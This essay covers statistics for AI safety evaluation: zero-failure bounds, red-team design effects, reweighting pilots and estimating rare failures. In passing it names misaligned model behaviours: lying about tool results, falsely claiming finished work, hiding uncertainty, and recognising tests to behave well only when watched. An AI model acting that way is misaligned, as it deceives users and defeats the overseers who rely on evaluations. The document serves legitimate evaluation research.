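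Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results or claiming to have finished work. In six such categories, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme cases may account for much of that gap, because it is based on raw rates, which can differ enormously when a behaviour hardly ever appears in one of the samples. But larger errors are to be expected in these categories, because WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. WildChat could be an even poorer guide to a coding agent, since Sheahan and Carroll checked the forecasts against ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which includes far less work by agents than Codex does.

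Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, while the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can often identify a wrong answer without the reasoning, but it can't easily detect whether the reasoning expressed doubt about that answer.

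Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to label misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates difficult test conversations, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether both methods detect serious misalignment or mainly reflect everyday faults such as inventing facts.

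The paper also acknowledges that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the grader with o3 changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and might have the same bias. A grader from another company would be a better check.

OpenAI validated both WildChat and its own method. Outside researchers can repeat the replay but not the comparison with real traffic, because only OpenAI has that traffic. They also don't know whether WildChat, which came from ChatGPT users, predicts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test public conversations against their own private data, which would help to answer this.

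Companies that build products on AI models also simulate use before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations, with made-up responses from some of the bank's systems. Staff can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and the tests have caught agents failing to use their tools properly. Nubank uses the simulation to find faults and compare versions rather than to reproduce real use exactly, and it bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

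## What it means when no failures are seen

If Nubank's staff run 100 simulated conversations and the agent handles all of them properly, they still can't conclude that it never fails. An agent that fails in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of getting through 100 without a failure. Developers of large AI models have the same problem when a pilot or a red-team campaign finds no failures.

### The rule of three

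If a model fails at rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time comes from setting this to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A pilot of 1,000 conversations with no failures therefore rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and only for conversations like the ones in the pilot.

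*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) examined published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. By the rule of three, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

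The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. Nor does it mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*, because that chance depends on what else is known about the model. If the previous model failed in 0.05% of conversations and the new one is similar, 0.3% is probably much too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should use such background information openly, since a deliberately cautious limit can lead to worse decisions when someone relies on it later. The advice is sensible, but a developer has an interest in choosing favourable background information. If it also publishes the number of trials, readers can calculate the limit themselves.

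Drug safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The results can be sobering. The earlier example had a pilot of 1,000 users, of whom only five were in distress. If the model failed with none of those five, its failure rate with people in distress could still be as high as 45%. (The 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate below about 30 trials, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

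How much a clean result shows also depends on how thoroughly evaluators looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If an AI developer's grader catches only half of all failures, finding none in 1,000 conversations rules out only failure rates above about 0.6%.

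Williams and colleagues built some of this caution into the 0.003% threshold in their prediction about new kinds of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. For their roughly 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%. Their threshold is nearly seven times as high because they assumed that the audit might miss any behaviour that appeared fewer than ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds of behaviour. The audit found none. They also assumed that it would catch everything that appeared ten times or more, but there is little evidence for this. If a behaviour had to appear 50 times before the audit detected it, the threshold would be about 0.01%.

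### When a few people make most of the attempts

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Two attempts by the same red-teamer usually aren't independent, because people tend to reuse their ideas. A hundred attempts by one person are therefore weaker evidence about a model than one attempt each by a hundred people.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

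Here *m* is the number of attempts per person. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if one person's attempts are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if all of a person's attempts have the same result. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. When *ρ* is 1, each person counts as a single observation, as Miller notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

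This formula assumes that everyone makes the same number of attempts. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, warn that using the average group size understates the problem when groups vary in size. One correction they give amounts to replacing *m* with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of attempts.

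Suppose 45 testers make 1,000 attempts in total and none succeeds. Five testers make 160 attempts each and the other 40 make five each, so about 11% of the testers make 80% of the attempts. (About 15% of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers made 80% of theirs.) Let *ρ* be 0.1.

| Calculation | Design effect | Effective attempts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
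| Average of 22 attempts per tester | 3.1 | about 320 | 0.9% |
| Actual attempts per tester | 13.8 | about 72 | 4.1% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs explains that using an effective sample size in a formula like the rule of three gives only a rough approximation. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between testers. For these 45 testers, with the same *ρ*, that model gives an upper limit of about 1.0%. This is lower than the limit in the last row because the 40 occasional testers also found nothing, and their results count for more than their 200 attempts would suggest. It is still more than three times the limit the developer would report if it treated all the attempts as independent.

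The choice of method for calculating confidence intervals matters for ordinary test questions too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated test results in which the questions came in related groups. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size tested.

Fixed prompt sets often contain groups of near-copies. If a developer writes 25 variations on each template and *ρ* is 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. Readers can rarely correct for this themselves. Kaur looked at nine reports that developers published between 2023 and 2025 and found only one harm rate given with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the reports gave enough information to work out how strongly the trials depended on each other.

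### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

The rule of three gives an upper limit but doesn't tell a regulator how much safer to consider a model after a clean test. Kaur's approach is to compare two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe and fails at rate *p*, or it is acceptable and fails half as often. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the unsafe model divided by the chance of one from the acceptable model:

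likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds to a tenth, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

If the unsafe model fails 1% of the time, 458 clean prompts lower the odds that the model is unsafe tenfold. Someone who began with even odds would then think there was about a 9% chance that it was unsafe. If the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds by only 0.77, which lowers the chance from 50% to about 43%. The two models would nearly always produce similar results on so few prompts.

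The number of prompts needed for a given shift is roughly proportional to 1/*p*. Kaur calculates these sample sizes:

| Unsafe model's failure rate | Odds halved | Odds 10 times lower | Odds 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is unsafe should fall before release depends on how bad a mistake would be and on the starting odds. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and starts from even odds. It should then require the odds to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% failure rate and 92,097 at 0.01%. A regulator that initially thought the model was nine times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe would need only an elevenfold reduction.

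Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given budget. She assumes that the largest feasible test is 100,000 prompts and that a result must at least halve the odds to be informative. Under these assumptions, a test with no failures cannot be informative if the unsafe model's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She argues that for behaviours that rare, developers should stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

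The exact boundary depends on her assumptions. A test as large as Williams and colleagues' would lower it to about 0.2 in 100,000 if the conversations were independent. If she assumed that an acceptable model never failed, a tenfold shift at a 1% failure rate would take 230 clean prompts instead of 458. Counting borderline answers as failures can also bring a behaviour above the boundary, but the result then applies to a broader kind of behaviour. Even with these changes, a test of a few hundred prompts is too small to provide useful evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

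Under Kaur's method, a single failure can also be evidence that a model is acceptable. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, it would fail about five times in 520, and an acceptable one would fail between two and three times. Seeing only one failure therefore cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of almost seven. If the unsafe model's failure rate is 0.1% instead, a single failure raises those odds by about half. In both cases, the failure proves that the behaviour can occur.

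### What makes a red-team campaign informative

The same reasoning applies to skilled attackers, who can provide far more evidence per trial than a list of prompts. What matters is how often a campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and how often it would succeed against an acceptable one. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − success rate against an unsafe model) / (1 − success rate against an acceptable model)

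Kaur uses invented success rates to show the effect:

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Effect of one clean campaign on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 times lower |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 times lower |
| 90% | 90% | none |

All three campaigns break the unsafe model 90% of the time, so a report that gave only this attack success rate would make them look equally good. But one clean campaign of the first kind is stronger evidence of safety than five of the second. It is about as strong as 4,400 clean prompts of a kind on which the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time. The third kind breaks nearly every model, so when it finds no failure, the attackers were just unlucky.

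This is an argument for investing in better attackers instead of longer lists of prompts, provided that the developer counts the trials properly. An expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each to the last response, has carried out one campaign, which counts as one trial. Counting it as 100 would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second trial would require another expert to start afresh without knowing what the first had tried.

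To estimate the first success rate, a developer can run the campaign against a model it knows is unsafe, just as a laboratory checks a medical test on a sample known to contain the disease. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If the developer knows only that this rate is below some limit, it can use the limit to estimate cautiously how much evidence a clean campaign provides.

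Evaluation awareness can make this check misleading. If the known unsafe model misbehaves openly but the new one recognises the test and behaves well, the check will overstate how well the campaign exposes unsafe models. More prompts may not help, because the new model can behave well on those too.

### A failure once in 10 million conversations

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in every 10 million. The chance that it appears at least once is

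1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

The simulation has about a 90% chance of showing no catastrophic failures. If the product then handles a billion conversations a month, about 100 of them will end in catastrophic failure.

The clean simulation would be consistent with the true failure rate of 1 in 10 million, which is 30 times lower than the upper limit of 3 in a million given by the rule of three. By Kaur's method, it would lower the odds that the model fails once in 10 million conversations, rather than once in 20 million, by only about 5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once, the developer would have to simulate about 30 million conversations, and the grader would have to recognise the failure when it appeared. Some methods can estimate rates too low to measure by counting failures, but they need more than a large random sample.

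### When the people it fails are missing

All these calculations assume that the trials come from the target population. If they don't, selection adds error beyond the stated limit, and that error can be far larger than the limit itself.

Suppose a model never fails with ordinary users or people in distress, but fails in 20% of conversations with hostile users, who make up 2% of the population. Its true failure rate is 0.4%. A developer runs a pilot with 10,000 people, none of them hostile, who hold one conversation each. The pilot produces no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. The true rate is about 13 times as high. With a million such people, the limit would fall to 0.0003%, and the true rate would be more than 1,300 times as high. A random sample of 10,000 users would have produced about 40 failures.

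As in Meng's Big Data Paradox, a larger pilot only adds false confidence. This pilot would show no failures whether the model failed with 20% of hostile users or with none, so the correct likelihood ratio for those two possibilities is 1, however many people take part. A developer that put 10,000 into Kaur's formula as though the sample were random would wrongly conclude that it had strong evidence of safety.

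Kaur makes the general point that, without an assumption connecting the test cases to real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. She also compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions, which is a reason to doubt that a clean result on either set applies to ordinary users. It may still apply to attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

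A developer that knows how many people its pilot missed can at least state an honest worst case. If the missing group is a share *w* of the population, and the model might fail with every one of them, the upper limit is

*w* + (1 − *w*) × 3/*n*

With 2% missing and 10,000 conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.03%, and the missing group accounts for 2 percentage points of that. Another million conversations with the same kinds of user would barely change the bound. A test with a few hundred hostile users could lower it a great deal, or would quickly show that the model fails with them.

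## Correcting for an unrepresentative sample

If a developer knows how often a model fails with each group of users, it can combine those rates to match the target population, even if its sample had the wrong mix of people. This is called reweighting. It uses the earlier weighted sum, but with the failure rates measured in the sample:

reweighted rate = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

As before, *w* is a group's share of the target population. The measured rate *m* covers only the group members in the sample.

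Demographers have made this kind of adjustment for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked what would justify it. In their example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles, estimate its effect at each age, and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. Their formula is

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*), summed over all values of *z*

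The asterisk marks New York, *y* is the outcome, *z* is age, and do(*x*) means the researchers assigned the treatment instead of observing who chose it. For an AI pilot, *x* would be access to the model, *y* a failure and *z* the user's group.

### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting gives the right answer, apart from chance error, if two assumptions hold. The first is comparability, which means that among people with the same recorded traits, being in the sample is unrelated to whether the model fails. The second is overlap, which *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) defines as every member of the target population having a non-zero chance of selection.

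Comparability is the harder assumption to defend. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022) call it untestable because the study has no outcomes for the people it left out (*Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*). In Allcott's energy trials, adjusting for recorded traits did not remove the bias, which is a reason not to take comparability for granted.

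Recording more traits makes comparability more plausible but overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no traits divide users into 1,024 possible groups, so a pilot of 1,000 people would leave some groups empty.

The choice of traits matters too. Pearl and Bareinboim consider what happens if the researchers record language skill instead of age. New Yorkers might have better language skills because they are older, in which case the treatment may affect them differently, or because they learn earlier, in which case no adjustment is needed. The recorded data could be the same in both cases.

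A developer would have this problem if it treated late-night use as a sign of distress. Suppose the pilot's late-night users are all programmers, with a failure rate of 0.1%. Among the public, half of late-night users are in distress, with a failure rate of 2%, and the other half have the same rate as the programmers. The true rate for late-night users is then 1.05%, but reweighting would count the pilot's programmers more heavily and still estimate it as 0.1%.

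*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) adds the condition that the treatment and the way of measuring outcomes must be the same in the study and the target population. Most of the methods it reviews adjust only for differences between people. If a developer changes the system prompt after a pilot, reweighting the pilot's users won't account for that change.

### Reweighting the pilot

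The pilot in the three-group example had 995 ordinary users, five users in distress and no hostile users. People in distress are 8% of the target population but 0.5% of the pilot, so each of the five has to count 16 times. Each ordinary user counts about 0.9 times.

The model fails with 2% of people in distress, so there is a 90% chance that it fails with none of these five. The developer would then estimate that the group adds nothing to the overall failure rate, when it adds 0.16 percentage points. If the model failed with one of the five, the group's measured failure rate would be 20% and its estimated contribution 1.6 points, ten times the true figure. The estimates from many such pilots would average out to the correct value, but no single pilot could produce an estimate close to it.

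The common check of effective sample size would not reveal the problem. The usual formula for weighted data divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. For this pilot it gives about 460, which seems like enough.

Reweighting can't account for the hostile users who make up 2% of the population, because the sample includes none of them. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) distinguishes groups with a small chance of inclusion, which may be sparse or absent in a particular sample, from groups with no chance of inclusion, for which researchers need further assumptions or a narrower target population. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) likewise explains that researchers may have to limit their conclusions to people who were eligible for the trial.

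A developer could therefore limit its claim to users who aren't hostile. The model's true failure rate with those users is 0.25% divided by 0.98, or about 0.26%. The claim would be honest, but it would leave out the hostile users, who account for most of the failures.

### Bounds on the failure rate

If the claim has to include hostile users, the developer can still work out how low or high the overall rate could be. Suppose that further testing has established the rates for ordinary users (0.1%) and people in distress (2%). Together they contribute 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 percentage points. The failure rate with hostile users must be somewhere between 0% and 100%, and they are 2% of the population, so

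0.25% + 2% × 0% ≤ *R* ≤ 0.25% + 2% × 100%

The overall rate *R* is between 0.25% and 2.25%. We can calculate this range if we know the share of hostile users, without assuming anything about how the model behaves with them.

The pilot alone would leave a much wider range. If the model failed with none of the five distressed users, its failure rate with that group could still be as high as 45%. If the ordinary users' failure rate of 0.1% is taken as known, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to about 5.7%. Having only five distressed users adds more to this uncertainty than having no hostile ones, but the developer can reduce it by recruiting more distressed users. With 300 of them and six failures, the 95% confidence interval for the group would be roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, and the group would add between 0.06 and 0.34 percentage points to the overall rate.

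In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, the economists Manski and Molinari (2020) used similar bounds to estimate how many people had been infected early in the pandemic, when hardly anyone had been tested. By April 6, 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test. Without any assumption about the rest, the infection rate could have been almost anything. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones, because testing generally required symptoms or contact with a known case. They also allowed for tests that missed infections. This gave a range of 0.1% to 51.7%, which is very wide but rests on assumptions most people would accept.

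Red-team results can narrow the range for an AI model in a similar way. The red team succeeded in 20% of conversations. If hostile users succeed no more often than that, the upper bound falls from 2.25% to 0.25% + 2% × 20% = 0.65%. This equals the true rate in this example because the red team was exactly as successful as real hostile users.

To use the red team's success rate as a ceiling on the rate for hostile users, the developer has to assume that the red team is at least as skilled and persistent as those users, and that failures are counted the same way for both groups. The red team must also face safeguards no stronger than the public does. Weaker safeguards would probably make its success rate too high, which is acceptable for a ceiling. Giving the red team too little time is more worrying, because it could make the ceiling too low.

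The red team's rate is also an estimate. If 20 of 100 independent attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 29%, and the upper bound on the overall rate would be about 0.83%.

A developer might also make the stronger assumption that hostile users succeed at least a quarter as often as the red team, which would raise the lower bound to 0.35%. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) describes this trade-off for Covid-19, where assuming stricter limits on how selectively people were tested made the bounds much tighter but less credible. The assumption that hostile users do no better than experts is easier to defend than any particular figure for how much worse they do.

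### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds allow for the worst possible case, which may be far-fetched. A sensitivity analysis instead estimates how much the people outside the sample would have to differ from those in it to overturn a claim.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Dahabreh and colleagues multiply the odds of the outcome among unsampled people by a factor *k*. If the model fails at rate *m* with the sampled members of a group, its failure rate with the unsampled members is

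*km* / (1 − *m* + *km*)

When *k* is 1, sampled and unsampled people with the same traits have the same failure rate, so comparability holds. The researcher can't learn the true value of *k* from the data, so they try a range of values and report the results. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) develops another framework for weighted estimates.

Suppose the developer has good estimates for all three groups, using red-team results for hostile users. Nearly everyone in the population is outside the sample, so the overall rate depends almost entirely on them.

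| Factor *k* | Ordinary | In distress | Hostile | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 2.0% | 20% | 0.65% |
| 1.5 | 0.15% | 3.0% | 27% | 0.92% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 3.9% | 33% | 1.16% |
| 4 | 0.40% | 7.5% | 50% | 1.96% |

A claim that the model fails in less than 1% of conversations would be wrong if *k* were above about 1.7. A claim of less than 2% would hold until *k* reached about 4.1.

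Whether 1.7 is a comfortable margin depends on how people got into the sample. A factor of 1.7 also means that, within each group, the odds of being in the sample are 1.7 times as high for people with whom the model works as for people with whom it fails. That ratio was about six in the original pilot before any adjustment. The missing hostile users accounted for some of this, but a remaining factor of 1.7 still seems quite possible. A developer that has compared volunteers with randomly chosen users in an earlier pilot could use the difference it found as a guide.

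### Sampling where failures are likely

A developer can also distort a sample on purpose and correct for it afterwards. This is called importance sampling, and it is useful when failures are too rare to find in a random sample.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is of a risky kind in which the model fails 1% of the time, and the model never fails in the others. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably contain no failures. If the developer makes half of the 10,000 conversations risky ones, it can expect 50 failures. Risky conversations are then 500 times as common as in real use, so the developer counts each failure as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50/500 divided by 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, the same as the true rate.

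The method's accuracy depends on how well the developer predicts where failures occur. Suppose one failure turns up in an ordinary conversation. Ordinary conversations are half as common in this sample as in real use, so that failure would count as about two and raise the estimate to around 21 in 100,000. Importance sampling also needs overlap, which means that the sample must include every kind of conversation where failures can occur. If the developer had sampled no ordinary conversations, it would never have found such failures.

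Researchers have applied the idea to the model's answers as well as to users' questions. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and some harmful answers appear only after thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without any special technique. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but after 10,000 answers per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

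To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/100 of a failure. The estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

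### Where rare-failure estimates collapse

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from the fact that safety training changes the probability of each word a model might write next. Their method has three steps:

1. Amplify: reverse the change that the training made, and keep going in that direction until failures are common.
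2. Locate: choose a level of amplification at which failures are frequent but not yet close to universal. This step uses the model's word probabilities, so nobody has to check whether each answer is a failure.
3. Estimate: check about 1,000 answers at that level for failures, then work back to the failure rate of the original model.

The last step can use importance sampling, but Reichherzer and colleagues preferred to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with amplification and extend that trend back to the unamplified model. They tested the method on coding tasks in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sometimes wrote insecure code. In 37 of 41 cases, the extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, including for some failures that occurred only a few times in 100,000 answers. Counting such rare failures directly can take hundreds of thousands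 of answers.

Two of the four exceptions, and the worst errors from importance sampling, came from longer pieces of code, which can be insecure in several ways. The table shows five of the 12 results for longer code. An estimate of 1 matches the direct count. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Direct count, per 100,000 | Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
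|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave a rate about 77 times too low because the amplified model failed in different ways from the original. The estimate also looked precise, with a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. In the second row, one unusual failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high, though the direct count there is based on only five failures.

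Extrapolation usually did better when coverage was low and worse when it was high. An evaluator can't use coverage to choose between the two estimates, because measuring it requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace. A large gap between the estimates, such as the factor of 100 in the first row, can warn an evaluator that at least one is wrong. A smaller gap doesn't show that either is accurate, since the estimates in the third row differed by a factor of only three and both were far too low.

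The method also needs the full word probabilities from two versions of the model, which an outside evaluator of a commercial product usually can't get. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on one model with fixed prompts, so it's not yet known how well it works on long conversations.

### From rare answers to real use

Even an accurate failure rate for one question is weak evidence of how often a model will fail across a whole population of users. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the developer also has to know which wordings people use.

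Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that automated red teaming finds severe failures but doesn't show how probable they are. Their method estimates that probability by breaking a rare event into steps. If 10% of prompts produce an unusually long answer, 10% of those produce a much longer one, and 10% of those produce an extreme one, the extreme answers have a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 tests, they could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote excessively long answers. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say the rates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

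In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere try to forecast what will happen when a model receives many more questions than it did in testing. They estimate the probability *p* that each test question produces the unwanted behaviour, even for questions that haven't yet done so, and then look at the riskiest ones. For each tenfold increase in the number of questions, −ln *p* for the riskiest one tends to shrink by about the same proportion, so they can extend the trend beyond the test.

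Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. Two more falls of a sixth, one for each tenfold increase in the number of questions, give 8.0, so the riskiest of 100,000 questions should have a chance of about 34 in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For questions seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but such a forecast could still help a developer that had seen no failures. The forecasts use only the ten riskiest test questions, so they can change a good deal depending on which questions are in the test set.

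Jones and colleagues also assume that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing test questions from past conversations or a small beta test, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses. The method therefore corrects for a test that is too small, but not for one with unrepresentative users. If a pilot had no hostile users, the method would forecast the riskiest questions from ordinary and distressed people but not those from hostile users.

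### Carrying a grader's calibration to another model

Developers often correct for errors in grading as well as for an unrepresentative sample. A cheap automated grader scores every answer, and a more accurate, more expensive one scores a few. The developer uses the answers scored by both to learn how to predict the better grader's scores from the automated grader's. This conversion may not work for a different model, even one that answers the same questions.

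Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this in *Causal Judge Evaluation* on 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap grader and GPT-5 the expensive one, and both scored answers from 0 to 1. The researchers used answers from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to learn the conversion, then applied it to four other set-ups. They also had GPT-5 score a small sample of answers from each set-up to check whether the converted scores were right on average.

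The conversion passed when tested on a copy of the same model, a larger Llama model and a version with a different system prompt. It failed on a model that Landesberg and Narayan had instructed to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-5's scores for that model averaged 0.31 lower than the converted scores, so the conversion would have made the model look much better than it was. Under Landesberg and Narayan's rules, an evaluator with this result should not report a quality level for the model unless they redo the conversion using that model's answers. They can still rank the model, because even its inflated score put it last.

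This is a sensible and fairly cheap way to handle a failed assumption. Landesberg and Narayan recommend having the expensive grader score 50 to 200 answers per model. The check covers only the average, though, so a conversion could pass while scoring answers too high for one group of users and too low for another. The experiment also used GPT-5 in place of human judgement, so it doesn't establish that people would agree with the scores.

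Landesberg and Narayan also tried to rank the models without generating new answers, by reweighting answers that the original model had written. After they smoothed the weights, the effective sample size was more than 80% of the actual one. But the method ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, about as well as guessing, partly because the original model had rarely written the kinds of answer that the other models typically give. As with the pilot's 460, a large effective sample size did not mean that the sample contained the right cases. The probabilities used to calculate the weights were also unreliable, and the experiment can't fully separate the two causes.

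### What developers have to record

A developer can make these corrections only if it collects the necessary data during the pilot. Degtiar and Rose note that the reporting guidelines for medical trials recognise that it is important to describe how far results generalise, but don't clearly explain how to test or estimate this. AI developers could start by keeping five kinds of record.

The developer needs a list of everyone it could have invited and a record of how it chose among them, so that it can estimate each group's chance of being in the sample.

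In the earlier pilot, the developer invited 1,000 random users, and 60% of the ordinary users, 30% of those in distress and 10% of the hostile ones accepted. The developer can correct for these differences only if it knows the acceptance rates. It would then count each ordinary participant 1.7 times, each distressed one 3.3 times and each hostile one ten times. This raises the expected failure rate from 0.25% to the correct 0.65%, provided that those who accepted are like the others in their group. The estimate would still be very uncertain because it would rest on about two hostile users.

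**User traits.** The developer has to record the same traits, in the same way, for participants and for the target population. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) encourages researchers to collect traits the way the common population datasets in their field do. In the heart-surgery study that Dahabreh and colleagues used, staff recorded the same details for 780 patients who joined the trial and 1,319 eligible patients who did not, but about a fifth of them still had some details missing.

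Traits such as distress are difficult to record because few people would report them on a sign-up form, and many would object to being asked. A developer could use an automated classifier to estimate them from conversations, but it would have to use the same classifier on the pilot and on general traffic. If it used a questionnaire for one and a classifier for the other, the five people counted as distressed in the pilot might be different kinds of people from the 8% counted as distressed in the population.

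If a pilot has no hostile users, the developer may have screened them out, or none may have happened to join. A larger sample can fix this only if they weren't screened out. The developer should also record which uses it blocked and who left early. Degtiar and Rose give the example of a trial that makes a treatment look safer because patients with severe side effects drop out. People who get bad advice from a chatbot may likewise stop using it, and the developer should keep their earlier failures in the data.

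The developer needs to know how many conversations each person had with each version of the product. If people in distress are 8% of users but hold 20% of conversations, they should get a weight of 20% in a per-conversation failure rate. If 2% of their conversations fail, they would then contribute 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, instead of the 0.16 they would contribute at a weight of 8%. The developer can also use these counts to calculate how much its results depend on a few heavy users.
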